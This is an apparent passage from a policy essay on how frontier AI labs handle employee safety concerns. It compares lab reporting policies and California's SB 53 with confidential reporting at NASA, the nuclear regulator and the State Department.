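Labs have good reasons to restrict some information. In 2024 the US Justice Department charged a Google engineer with copying AI trade secrets to a personal account while he was secretly affiliated with AI companies in China. A jury convicted him in January 2026. Google had been enforcing its need-to-know policy for years by then, but the policy could not stop an employee from stealing material he needed for his job. It may still have limited how much he could take.

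Insiders can misuse other kinds of access too. The Justice Department's *Two Former Twitter Employees And A Saudi National Charged* describes charges that two Twitter employees took private information from users' accounts for Saudi officials. Labs also hold very sensitive user data, since people tell chatbots about their health, work and relationships. But an engineer rarely needs to read users' conversations to judge whether a safety test was too short, and Google protected user data even when the company was most open with staff.

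SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) reports that OpenAI tightened its restrictions faster after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025. OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Limiting what employees can read does little to prevent this, because an outsider can collect the outputs by using the public product. The episode was therefore a weak argument for hiding projects from staff, though it was a good reason to take competitors more seriously.

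In October 2026 the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device behind a television in a conference room. Prosecutors allege that he wanted to capture sensitive conversations and had no authority to enter the room. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that OpenAI fired him and said it had no sign that he had improperly accessed source code, customer data or model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

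The engineer pleaded not guilty. A judge granted him bail in November, and his trial is due in January. His lawyers said prosecutors had acknowledged finding no new evidence for their theory that he stole trade secrets, and prosecutors replied that the investigation was not over, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI窃听案嫌犯获准100万美元保释，将戴电子脚镣居家候审* (2026), a Chinese report based on CNBC's coverage.

Even if the accusation is true, the case only partly supports compartmentalisation. OpenAI had already restricted both projects and the room, and someone shut out of a conversation has more reason to bug it. But according to the complaint, the engineer used an internal tool to look up meeting rooms and calendars, so fairly open information may have helped him. OpenAI also put a camera in the room after finding the device. Cameras may catch a spy, but if they became common, staff could become warier of discussing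 private worries in the office.

Thieves and dissenters usually want different information. A thief would most want the model's weights, code and training methods, while an engineer with a safety concern needs the test schedule, the results and the reasons for launching. A lab could therefore restrict access to the first group and open the second to most of its staff. Some of the second group is also sensitive, however. A report on whether a model can help make a biological weapon may be dangerous to circulate, and competitors can learn about upcoming models from test results. A summary can often leave out the dangerous details, but it may also leave out the detail that would have alarmed a careful reader.

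Another compromise is to leave documents open but trace who reads them, as Anthropic did with its bankers. Watermarks deter leaks and help a company correctly identify the leaker. But access logs would also show that the engineer had been reading another team's results, and Google's experience suggests that some honest readers would stop looking. A lab could reduce this fear by promising in writing never to treat reading a safety document as misconduct.

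### A worked example of readers and leaks

Suppose that each person who reads a document has a 1% chance of spotting a flaw and raising it, and a 0.1% chance of leaking the document. Both numbers are invented. If readers act independently, the chance that at least one of n readers does something that each does with probability p is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Readers | Chance that someone raises the flaw | Chance of a leak |
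|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 2,000 | Nearly 100% | 86% |

Expanding the audience from 100 to 300 readers raises the chance of detecting a flaw by 32 percentage points and the risk of a leak by 16. Going from 300 to 2,000 adds only 5 points to the chance of detection but about 60 to the risk of a leak. If the lab considers a missed flaw ten times as bad as a leak, the best number of readers is about 500. If it considers a missed flaw a hundred times as bad, the best number rises only to about 760, because with that many readers someone will almost certainly have raised the flaw.

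This seems to favour a middle course between telling everyone and telling almost no one. But the result depends heavily on the assumption of independence, which is unrealistic for both detection and leaks.

Readers may rely on one another to speak up, which is Hirschman's free-rider problem. If each reader's chance of raising the flaw falls to 0.05% when there are 2,000 of them, the chance that at least one raises it is about 63%, the same as with 100 readers at 1%. Readers also share blind spots. Two thousand software engineers may all miss a flaw that one virologist would notice, so who the readers are can matter more than how many there are. And if they have all just watched a manager humiliate a dissenter, they may all stay silent.

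Leaks also cluster in certain documents. If each reader had a 0.1% chance of leaking it, a post open to the 2,500 employees Anthropic had in February would have had a 92% chance of leaking. Amodei posts on Slack throughout the week, and few of his posts seem to have reached the press, so the rate for ordinary posts must be much lower. Suppose that one document in ten is highly controversial and each reader has a 1% chance of leaking it, while nobody leaks the other nine. The average is still 0.1%, but with 300 readers, a highly controversial document has a 95% chance of leaking. A company that learns this will be most tempted to hide its most controversial documents, which are often the ones a safety dissenter most needs to see.

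The two columns also affect each other, because people whose warnings are ignored may be more likely to leak. Dragonfly fits this pattern, since Zunger said staff had repeatedly raised human rights concerns that the project's leader did not take seriously. One case can't show how large the effect is, but even a modest one would change the result. If ignoring warnings raises each reader's chance of leaking from 0.1% to 0.5%, the risk of a leak with 300 readers rises from 26% to 78%. With 100 readers, the higher rate gives a risk of 39%, so a lab that shows the document to 100 people and ignores their warnings is more likely to have a leak than one that shows it to 300 and takes their warnings seriously.

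## Confidential reporting in aviation, nuclear regulation and other fields

Showing a test result to more people helps only if someone who spots a flaw is willing to report it. US aviation encourages people to report problems by publicising the problems but hiding the names of those who report them. Such a system is confidential, meaning that whoever receives a report knows who sent it but keeps the name secret, whereas in an anonymous system nobody knows who sent it.

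### How the aviation system works

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop on its approach to Dulles Airport in Virginia, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too soon. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots about the incident, but NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) explains that no system existed for telling pilots at other airlines.

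The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, set up a voluntary reporting programme in 1975. According to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, the FAA recognised that people would be less likely to trust the programme because the agency also punishes pilots who break its rules. It therefore asked NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, to receive the reports. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) since April 1976.

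Anyone can report an incident or a hazard. Of the 8,846 reports in February 2026, airline and air-taxi pilots sent 53%, other civilian pilots 16%, flight attendants 15% and mechanics only 3%.

Reporting can also protect people from punishment for their own mistakes. In the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the agency promises not to fine people or suspend their licences for a violation if they meet four conditions:

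- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or evidence that the person was unqualified.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- The person sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of when they noticed or should have noticed it.

The FAA can still record the violation, and it can investigate if it hears about the incident from someone else. It will not ask NASA for the report, but NASA passes on reports of crimes and accidents with the names attached. The first condition can be stricter than it sounds. The law firm Shackelford describes a case in which the National Transportation Safety Board agreed that an airman's conduct was not deliberate but ruled that it was not inadvertent either.

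NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* sets out what happens to a report. Two analysts screen it within five working days. They are experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics, so they can recognise a serious hazard even when it is poorly described. They may phone the reporter for clarification. NASA then sends back the strip of the form that carries the reporter's name, stamped with the date as proof of filing for the FAA, and keeps no copy. Analysts remove any other details that could identify someone, and NASA eventually destroys the original report. In 2021 the FAA said that NASA had never breached a reporter's confidentiality.

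NASA keeps a reporter's name only long enough to ask follow-up questions. Staff at an anonymous hotline may never be able to ask them, while a company that keeps the name on file leaves the reporter exposed to any future manager with access to it.

NASA publishes selected reports in a searchable database and a monthly newsletter, which usually gets more than 1.5 million reads a year. It also sends hazard alerts to organisations that can fix the problem, though it can't order them to act. After a 2023 alert about confusing taxiway markings, Los Angeles airport said it would enlarge a painted "X" and move it closer to the runway edge.

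The system received about 400 reports a month when it began and now generally receives more than 10,000. The total has passed 2.3 million, and NASA has issued over 8,150 alerts, or about one for every 280 reports.

In its 2025 *Supporting Statement*, NASA expected about 126,000 aviation reports a year, of which airlines would forward about 107,000 (85%) from their own reporting systems. Most reporters would therefore have already told their employer, so the large number of reports doesn't show how many people would have stayed silent without NASA. NASA also concedes that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented.

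The bigger problem for an AI lab is that the FAA's waiver protects people only from the regulator. An engineer who thinks three days of testing was too short has broken no rule and is afraid of a manager. NASA's equivalent system for railways fits this case better, because participating rail companies sign agreements that also protect people who report from punishment at work. It receives only about 4,000 reports a year. Each system costs NASA about $3 million a year, which a frontier AI company could easily afford.

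### Signed objections at the nuclear regulator

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses nuclear plants, has formal procedures for its own staff to disagree with its decisions. The NRC's *Raising a Differing View in an Innovative Environment* describes two of them. An employee who helps write or review a draft document can file a non-concurrence before the agency adopts it. Once the agency has taken a position, any employee or contractor can file a differing professional opinion (DPO).

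The engineer with the short tests works on a chat product and would probably have no role in the launch document, so under the NRC's rules they would have to wait until the lab had officially decided to launch to file an objection. A lab that copied the NRC's procedures could avoid this delay by opening the first procedure to everyone who can read the draft.

A non-concurrence can delay a decision. Harrison (2018) reported in *Differing Views Program Improvement Project*, an internal review, that managers at the time needed a "compelling reason" to sign a document before they had finished evaluating the objection. A differing professional opinion (DPO) usually goes to a three-person panel, after which a senior manager decides and the filer can appeal. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) accepts anonymous DPOs, but Harrison considered confidentiality impractical for non-concurrences. People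 working on a document would presumably notice who had refused to agree to it. DPO filers can also go to the NRC's inspector general or to Congress.

Few people use either procedure. The NRC (2014) counted 28 DPOs since 2004 and 24 decisions on them, but did not report how many of those decisions changed the agency's position. By 2026 staff were using the two procedures about ten times a year or less, although the agency makes thousands of decisions annually. The NRC says this is because informal conversations settle most disagreements. This is plausible, but Harrison notes that nobody can count those conversations, and that the number of formal objections can rise or fall for good or bad reasons.

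In 2014 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission was encouraged by survey results showing that only 15% of staff would be unwilling to use its Differing Professional Opinion process. But 18% worried that using it could affect their careers, and another 46% were unsure whether it could.

The people who had objected gave conflicting accounts. The NRC surveyed the 12 DPO filers who still worked there, and nine replied. All nine said management had heard their views, seven said the process had improved the final decision, and six had received an award. A 2013 survey of people who had filed non-concurrences found far more negative experiences. Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014) reports that 75% said they received poor performance reviews afterwards, 63% felt excluded from work activities, and only 32% said managers had fully considered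 their views before deciding. The NRC's inspector general substantiated several of the complaints about reviews.

The DPO survey left out anyone who had quit, which may explain part of the gap. Non-concurrence may also cause more resentment because it interrupts a colleague's work on a nearly finished document. Both groups were small, though, and people with a grievance may have been more likely to answer.

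Surveys of the whole NRC staff are more reliable, and typically had response rates of nearly 80%. Lochbaum (2018), in *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment*, quotes the 2015 results, in which only 68% said they could raise any concern without fear of retaliation, and 20% had heard of someone who met a negative reaction within the past year after raising a differing view. The NRC's internal study found only about five reports of possible reprisal over three years. A few cases can frighten a large workforce if people talk about them, as Milliken's interviewees talked about how their bosses had treated colleagues.

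David Lochbaum, a nuclear safety campaigner at the Union of Concerned Scientists, concluded that the NRC had a "chilled work environment". The agency's own study more cautiously found that perceptions of reprisal might inhibit staff, but that the data did not conclusively show that reprisal was pervasive. This seems a fair reading, though a safety regulator should still be worried when about a third of its staff don't say they can raise any concern without fear.

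Harrison collected more than 400 concerns about the procedures. Filers mostly doubted whether the procedures worked, while the managers who decided cases mostly complained about the time they took. He recommended publicizing outcomes more and having an ombudsman resolve disputes early. The US Food and Drug Administration had reported better survey results after making differing opinions more visible to its staff.

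In March 2026 the NRC adopted much of what the managers wanted. According to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026), a non-concurrence had historically taken 59 business days, and the new target is 11 to 15. The target for DPOs fell from 135 business days to between 11 and 21. Staff assigned to a case will work only on that case, and a screening tool will rank each objection by its importance for safety. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025) had also recommended faster reviews and scaling the response to an issue's safety significance.

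Dissenters also benefit from fast answers. A lab that took 59 business days to answer the engineer would probably have launched the model long before it replied, unless it had agreed to wait. The screening tool is riskier, because people often disagree about how important the problem is. If the head of testing thinks three days was plenty, and the screeners share that view, the engineer's objection will get little attention when it most needs a fresh look.

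The procedures at least put objections in front of decision-makers. In a paper proposing changes to reactor inspections, NRC staff told the commissioners about a non-concurrence over how inspectors decide which findings are more than minor. The Commission still approved revised criteria in March 2026 (Herrera, 2026, *Staff Requirements*).

Outsiders may now read many more of these objections. In a September 2026 letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), Senator Patty Murray and Representative Marcy Kaptur asked the NRC for every non-concurrence and DPO filed on its sweeping rule changes, and for management's replies. Managers who expect Congress to read their replies have a reason to write better ones. But some staff may have objected on the understanding that only colleagues would see their names, and future dissenters may be more careful.

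### When a confidential channel becomes a petition

The State Department's Dissent Channel lets US diplomats and other staff object to foreign policy without going through their bosses. The department created it in 1971, during the Vietnam War. Messages go to the department's Policy Planning Staff, which shares them with the Secretary of State's office and must give the senders a substantive reply, normally within 30 to 60 working days. The department knows who the senders are, but its rules forbid reprisals and limit who else may see a message.

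In January 2017 President Trump temporarily barred citizens of seven mostly Muslim countries from entering the United States. Diplomats drafted a dissent cable against the order and passed it from embassy to embassy for signatures. The press published a draft before the diplomats had submitted the cable. The White House press secretary, Sean Spicer, said the diplomats "should either get with the program or they can go". By the next day, around 1,000 people had signed, according to The New York Times.

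A document is very hard to keep secret if a thousand people must read it before signing. If each reader had a 0.1% chance of leaking it, the invented figure from the earlier example, the chance of at least one leak among 1,000 readers would be 63%, and many people probably read the cable without signing. Once the cable was public, Spicer could treat it as disloyalty instead of advice. Federal courts blocked the order within days, so nobody can know whether the cable would have persuaded anyone if it had stayed confidential.

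Their numbers made the diplomats harder to punish, and a thousand signatures were strong evidence that the objection was widespread. But the thousandth signature gave the Secretary of State almost no further evidence about whether the policy was wrong. A petition is most useful when leaders doubt that many people object, but one well-informed message can be enough when they are missing a fact.

In July 2021, about two dozen staff at the US embassy in Kabul sent a cable through the State Department's dissent channel. They warned that the Taliban were advancing quickly and urged the department to speed up its evacuation plans. The department said that the Secretary of State, Antony Blinken, had read the cable and replied. The channel delivered a specific warning to him in confidence, though perhaps too late to make much difference. The press learned of the cable only after Kabul fell in August.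 When a House committee demanded it in 2023, the department resisted for months, arguing that disclosure would discourage future dissent, but eventually let members read a version without the names.

If the engineer spends a week collecting signatures for longer tests, the head of the lab may first hear about the problem from a reporter. It would probably be better to send the evidence confidentially and ask colleagues to sign only if the lab ignores it.

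### What corporate hotlines can tell us

Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch's *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020) provides the best large-scale evidence on confidential reporting inside companies. It uses data from NAVEX Global, which runs hotlines for other firms. Stubben and Welch wrote in Harvard Business Review that their sample included more than 1.2 million internal reports by employees of US public companies.

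Companies whose employees filed more reports later had fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits. An increase of one standard deviation in use of the reporting system, roughly the typical gap between a company and the average, was associated with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4% less in settlements over three years.

This is useful evidence against the assumption that a busy hotline means a company is in trouble, but it doesn't show that hotlines prevent problems. Honest, well-managed companies may both encourage reports and break fewer laws, and statistical controls can't fully capture how well a company is managed. A lab also can't improve its safety just by increasing the number of reports, because many of them could be unrelated to safety.

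The result may also not apply to safety dissent. Many hotline reports concern harassment, theft or disputes between colleagues, and a company can lose money in court over any of these. A lab that launches a dangerous model after legal but inadequate testing might face no fine or lawsuit for years.

### The price of hiding the name

An anonymous report is harder to follow up. If an engineer writes only that "the tests were too short", an investigator needs to ask which tests, and what the engineer thinks longer ones would find. Some hotlines let investigators exchange messages with the reporter without learning their name, but this works only if the reporter logs in again.

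Anonymous reports may also be less convincing. In the earlier two-warnings example, one warning raised the chance of danger from 20% to 37%, above the 25% at which the lab should delay the launch. Suppose the head of the lab believes that three in four anonymous warnings come from people who ran no test and are no more accurate than a coin toss. The same warning then raises the chance of danger to only 23%, and the launch goes ahead. Attaching the test log would solve this, but the log may show who ran the test.

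In a small team, a dissenter may be identifiable even without a name. In its *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018), the NRC explained that it had blacked out parts of its reprisal study because so few people had filed DPOs that their survey answers might identify them. Lochbaum obtained an uncensored page from a confidential source and argued that it identified nobody. The page showed that everyone who answered the 2016 survey of DPO filers reported negative consequences, though he conceded that "everyone" might have been one person. Outsiders can't easily tell whether confidentiality is protecting dissenters or sparing managers embarrassment.

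How well anonymity protects someone who files a report depends heavily on how many people could have written it. Suppose that six people have seen the test schedule, and one of them, an engineer, has already complained about it to the manager. When an anonymous report arrives, the manager thinks the engineer is five times as likely to have written it as any one of the others. The chance that the engineer wrote it is then 50%. If 300 people can open the schedule, the chance drops to under 2%.

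Anonymity is therefore much more effective when access is open than when information is compartmentalised. Access logs can undo the benefit of open access. If only eight of the 300 are logged as having opened the schedule, the manager's suspicion of the engineer rises to 42%.

In the example, the engineer is the main suspect only because they tried talking to the manager first. So people who expect to need anonymity later may skip that conversation, even though it is often the quickest way to fix a problem.

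Labs should probably offer anonymous reporting but not rely on it. A confidential channel in which a trusted outsider knows the reporter's name, as NASA briefly does, keeps most of the protection of anonymity and allows follow-up questions. Even a vague anonymous warning is still better than silence from people who won't trust anyone with their name.

### What AI labs would need

NASA takes confidential reports from staff across the aviation industry and publishes the lessons, but no organisation does this for frontier AI. California requires large frontier developers to provide an anonymous internal channel, but a report made there can stay inside one company. Like the airline that narrowly missed the mountain, a lab that discovers a faulty setting has made its safety tests unreliable can warn its own staff while a competitor makes the same mistake.

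An outside body that received safety reports from lab staff would need experts who can judge claims about models, as NASA's pilots and mechanics can for planes. It would also need the labs' trust, because a useful description of a flaw could reveal trade secrets or help someone misuse a model. Finally, the labs would need to promise, as the railways did, not to punish people who report, since a regulator's waiver of penalties would do little to protect someone who had broken no rule.

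NASA also receives thousands of aviation reports a month, so it can combine several accounts of one event, notice patterns, and publish a story without making its author obvious. The few frontier AI companies employ far fewer people than aviation does, and a dispute over a particular launch may happen only once. But smaller mistakes, such as running a test on the wrong version of a model, are probably common enough for a shared system to be useful.

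Pilots and controllers also share detailed rules. The TWA crew descended to 1,800 feet before reaching the part of the approach where that altitude was safe, and any pilot who read a report of the earlier near miss would have recognised the error. AI developers have no comparable rule for how many days of testing a new model needs. An analyst at an outside body could confirm that the tests lasted three days and pass the engineer's concern to the lab anonymously, but someone with authority over the launch would still have to judge whether three days was enough.

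## Reporting channels inside AI companies

Frontier AI has no equivalent of NASA's reporting system, so an engineer who thinks three days of testing was too short has to rely mainly on the employer's own channels. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published rules for their channels, and OpenAI's are more detailed.

### The short tests at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) separates misconduct from AI safety concerns. Misconduct includes breaking the law or company policy. An AI safety concern is any good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, other people or society. OpenAI's examples include gaps in "launch processes", so a concern about the short tests qualifies. The engineer needs only a reasonable belief that the concern needs more attention. This is a much lower standard than the unspoken rule that people need solid data before they speak.

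The label matters because misconduct gets a formal investigation and a safety concern doesn't. If the testing team deliberately broke a company rule requiring ten days of tests, the engineer could report misconduct. If no rule set a minimum, the engineer could report only a safety concern, however dangerous the model might be.

OpenAI prefers that employees raise safety concerns in ordinary research, product and launch discussions, because judging those concerns takes a lot of context. But employees can go to the Compliance team at any time, so the engineer can bypass a manager who chose the three-day schedule. They can also report anonymously through the Integrity Line, which OpenAI introduced in April 2024 and Compliance manages. Compliance can exchange messages with an anonymous reporter through the line. OpenAI says it can't access metadata that would identify the reporter, but the details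 of the engineer's report may still reveal who wrote it.

Under the policy, employees who dislike a decision should also consider whether it followed from good intentions, sound reasoning and meaningful debate. If so, "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong". This advice is sensible and probably prevents some pointless reports, but an engineer who was not in the launch meeting cannot know how good the debate was.

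At OpenAI, compliance reviews a safety concern with experts on the subject. The company says the goal is to determine whether the right decision-makers have enough information. Compliance may conclude that they do, or take the concern to senior leadership, the company's internal safety group or the board's safety committee.

If the head of the lab already knows the tests took three days and thinks that was enough, compliance could end its review without anyone reconsidering whether it was. The process is therefore better suited to passing on a fact that leaders have missed than to challenging a judgement they have already made.

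The engineer may also wait a long time for an answer. OpenAI aims to acknowledge misconduct reports within two business days and normally gives an update within 30 days, but it sets no such deadlines for safety concerns. It promises to tell anonymous users of the Integrity Line when the review has ended, and warns that not every concern will be resolved to the employee's complete satisfaction. The policy does not delay a launch during the review, so if the model launches on Tuesday, the answer could come after the public has started using it.

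OpenAI prohibits retaliation, which it defines as adverse action taken because someone raised a concern, or meant to discourage people from raising one. Its examples include dismissal, demotion and a pattern of deliberately isolating someone. The isolation example is valuable because the office workers Milliken and colleagues interviewed often feared becoming outcasts. OpenAI excludes "honest feedback or performance management" from the definition. A company needs some exception like this because a person who reports a concern may also be bad at their job, but a vindictive manager can use it to disguise a punishment. Sayidali and colleagues similarly argue that almost no one can prove that a disputed dismissal at OpenAI in January 2026 was retaliation.

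The engineer may also report to any government authority, including Congress, without telling OpenAI first. However, the policy lists unauthorised disclosure to the media as misconduct. According to the policy's appendix for the European Union, the law there may protect someone who goes public in limited circumstances, such as an imminent danger to the public or a failure by the company or authorities to act in time.

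### AIWI's assessment and the risk of reporting internally

*OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), compares OpenAI's expanded 13-page policy with the three-page version from October 2024. AIWI found that OpenAI had at least partly addressed eight of the group's 13 recommendations, including three of the five it considered critical. AIWI welcomed the larger role for Compliance because the old system relied heavily on the legal team, whose main duty is to protect the company.

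AIWI also praised the new deadlines. That praise seems too generous where safety dissent is concerned, since the deadlines appear only in the section on misconduct.

AIWI could not tell how independent Compliance was from executives, or whether the promise of no retaliation gave employees any rights they could enforce in court beyond those the law already guaranteed. OpenAI promised only in its EU appendix to get a reporter's consent before revealing their identity, and it described no way to appeal. An appeal would probably help the engineer most, since the first review could end as soon as Compliance found that the right person had made the decision.

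AIWI advises employees to see a lawyer before they raise a high-stakes concern internally. In support, its *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) states that people who reported internally first made up 75% of successful whistleblower cases at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in 2021, but 95% of the retaliation cases the SEC documented.

The 95% mostly reflects how many people report internally first. But if the 75% held for all whistleblowers, those who reported internally first would still have faced retaliation about six times as often as those who went straight to the SEC. This estimate is rough because successful whistleblowers may not be typical. An obvious explanation for the gap is that a company can't punish someone it doesn't know has complained. The figures are therefore a better argument for hiding whistleblowers' names inside companies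 than for avoiding internal channels.

US law can make the problem worse. AIWI notes that, under the Supreme Court's *Digital Realty* ruling, the Dodd-Frank Act's protection against retaliation does not cover people who report to their employer but not to the SEC. Dodd-Frank is a financial law and would rarely apply to a dispute over model testing. But where it does apply, it gives a cautious employee a reason to go to the SEC before the company has a chance to fix the problem.

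### Anthropic's narrower policy

In December 2025 Anthropic published a policy for reporting suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from its models. AIWI called this a partial whistleblowing policy because Anthropic handled other kinds of wrongdoing under policies it had not published. AIWI also noted that Anthropic was the first frontier company to publish such a policy without pressure from a regulator or a scandal.

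The main commitments now appear in the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*. They compare with OpenAI's rules for AI safety concerns as follows.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| What staff can report | Any good-faith concern about harm from its AI | Possible breaches of the scaling policy |
| Anonymous reports | Yes | Yes |
| Who receives reports | Compliance | A choice of recipients, including the Responsible Scaling Officer |
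| What happens next | A review that is not a formal investigation | A prompt investigation, with corrective action if the report is substantiated |
| What the board learns | Compliance may escalate to its safety committee | Quarterly updates on all reports |
| What the reporter learns | When the review has ended, if they used the anonymous line | No commitment in the scaling policy |
| Retaliation | Prohibited, with a definition and examples | A promise to protect reporters |

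OpenAI's policy covers far more kinds of concern, but Anthropic promises more for the concerns its policy covers. The engineer could report the short tests under Anthropic's policy if the company had committed to longer ones. Otherwise, the engineer would probably have to report them another way.

Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* lists an emergency system for incidents involving harmful uses of its services and a general forum for suggesting safety improvements. The forum fits the short tests better, but Anthropic describes only the channel for breaches of its scaling policy as anonymous. If colleagues can see who wrote each forum post, using the forum may feel more like objecting in a meeting than making a confidential report.

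Anthropic's unpublished rules may be broader than its published ones. In late 2025, the company told the Future of Life Institute that its whistleblowing policy explicitly covered credible safety concerns that might not violate any specific policy. Employees can presumably read the internal rules, but outsiders can't confirm that answer from the published ones.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer approves relevant decisions to develop or deploy models and also receives reports that the company has broken its scaling policy. An engineer could therefore end up complaining about a launch to the person who approved it. To address this conflict of interest, Anthropic also lets staff take complaints to at least one executive who does not report to the officer, or to a board member if the complaint is about the officer's own conduct. When Anthropic first published the reporting policy, complaints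 about the officer went to the company's president, according to AIWI, so adding a board member was an improvement.

Quarterly updates to the board are useful too, because they include reports that Anthropic could not substantiate. If five people complain about rushed testing in a year and investigators dismiss each complaint separately, the board could still notice the pattern.

Anthropic promises not to use non-disparagement terms in a way that could discourage people from publicly raising safety concerns, but this promise does not itself permit them to publish confidential test results. OpenAI's policy is clearer about an employee's right to take information to the authorities.

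A reporting channel also depends on what information staff can see. Anthropic has committed to sharing its full reports on catastrophic risk with at least 200 employees, and lightly redacted versions with all staff who have regular clearance. These employees can compare the company's promises with what they see at work.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published their whistleblowing policies by January 2026, according to AIWI. It is unclear whether any of them did so later in the year. Google's general code of conduct is public, and Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that several internal policies also covered whistleblowing. xAI said it had a policy but kept it private. The institute published no answers from Meta.

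Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* (December 2025) reports that neither Meta nor Google's parent company, Alphabet, answered questions about whether they would publish. One AI company, which AIWI declined to name, had sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign for publication. That company may still treat its own dissenters well, but the letter is unlikely to encourage an employee who is already nervous about speaking up.

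The institute's questionnaire gives some information about the private policies. xAI said its policy explicitly covered only violations of laws and regulations, whereas OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind said theirs also covered credible safety concerns that might not violate a specific policy. If these answers were accurate, an engineer who objected to short but legal tests would have had a weaker claim to protection at xAI than at the other three companies. All four said they allowed anonymous reports, though xAI did not specify any technical measures to protect the reporter's identity.

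These answers need checking because companies have a reason to choose the most flattering option. All four companies said that their whistleblowing staff could investigate senior management and hire outside experts without approval, so the question revealed no difference between them. Yet AIWI could not confirm from OpenAI's published policy that Compliance is independent.

Another question was whether companies protected disclosures to outsiders such as regulators, accredited journalists and civil-society groups when internal channels failed. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all chose "Full". OpenAI noted that its policy specifically protected disclosures to government agencies. Its current policy treats unauthorised disclosures to the media as misconduct, so a reader who saw only "Full" could be dangerously misled. Google DeepMind's policy was private, so outsiders could not check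 its answer.

### What California requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has required parts of these channels since January 2026. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million count as large developers and have extra duties.

Outsiders can struggle to tell which companies qualify, because developers don't always reveal how much computing power they use. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research group LawAI, found in January 2026 that OpenAI was the only publicly known large developer. Anthropic seems to consider itself covered, since it has published a framework for complying with the law.

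The law's text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), protects people in two overlapping ways. Under one of them, any employee can report a violation of the law, including a large developer's failure to follow its own published safety framework. This fills part of the gap that *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* identified. If the engineer's lab had published a commitment to ten days of testing and then ran three, the engineer could now report a legal violation.

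If the lab made no such commitment, the engineer would need the law's protection for reporting catastrophic risk. That protection applies only to "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A member of the testing team would probably qualify, but an engineer who noticed the problem while working on a chat product probably would not.

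Even a covered employee needs reasonable cause to believe there is a specific and substantial danger. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. In that incident, a model must also help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commit a cyberattack or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escape its developer's or user's control. LawAI worries that these conditions will discourage reports, because risks from AI are new and hard to quantify. For example, an engineer can show that a model's tests were short, but it is much harder to show that the short tests could lead to more than 50 casualties in one incident.

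Large developers must give covered employees a way to report anonymously. The company must give the person who made the report monthly updates on its investigation and on what it has done in response. It must also share the reports and its responses at least once a quarter with its officers and directors, except any who are accused of wrongdoing.

AIWI found that OpenAI's policy doesn't explicitly promise the monthly updates or the quarterly briefings, though the company may provide both in practice. The policy goes beyond the law by not limiting the anonymous line to covered employees. This also makes reporters harder to identify, which matters because, as LawAI notes, the law doesn't explicitly forbid companies from trying to identify them.

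A covered employee needs only good faith to use the anonymous channel, but needs reasonable cause to be protected from retaliation under the same part of the law. An employee who reports an honest but poorly supported hunch could therefore use the channel correctly, be identified by a colleague, and have no claim under that part of the law if the company retaliated.

The law gives employees stronger protection once a case reaches court. The employee must show that the report was probably a contributing factor in the punishment, and the company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action anyway. This makes it harder to disguise retaliation as performance management. A judge deciding whether to temporarily block a dismissal must also consider whether the dismissal would frighten other covered employees.

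LawAI notes that California can fine a company up to $10,000 for violating SB 53's whistleblower protections, compared with up to $1 million for other violations of the law. A company with annual revenue of $500 million takes in $10,000 about every ten minutes. Damages from an employee's lawsuit could be a stronger deterrent than the fine, but only if the employee is willing to sue.

California's AI whistleblower law also leaves out contractors, whom labs often use to test models. A California Legislature analysis lists their removal among the amendments to the bill. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticised late amendments that narrowed eligibility. "Illusion" is too harsh, since the law protects any employee who reports a broken safety framework, but the warning is fair for contractors who assume they are covered.

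The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that they could expose trade secrets. But Anthropic openly supported SB 53, according to Transformer. Anthropic had criticised the whistleblower terms of an earlier California bill, SB 1047. The governor vetoed that bill, which defined employees more broadly than SB 53.

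### Protection outside California

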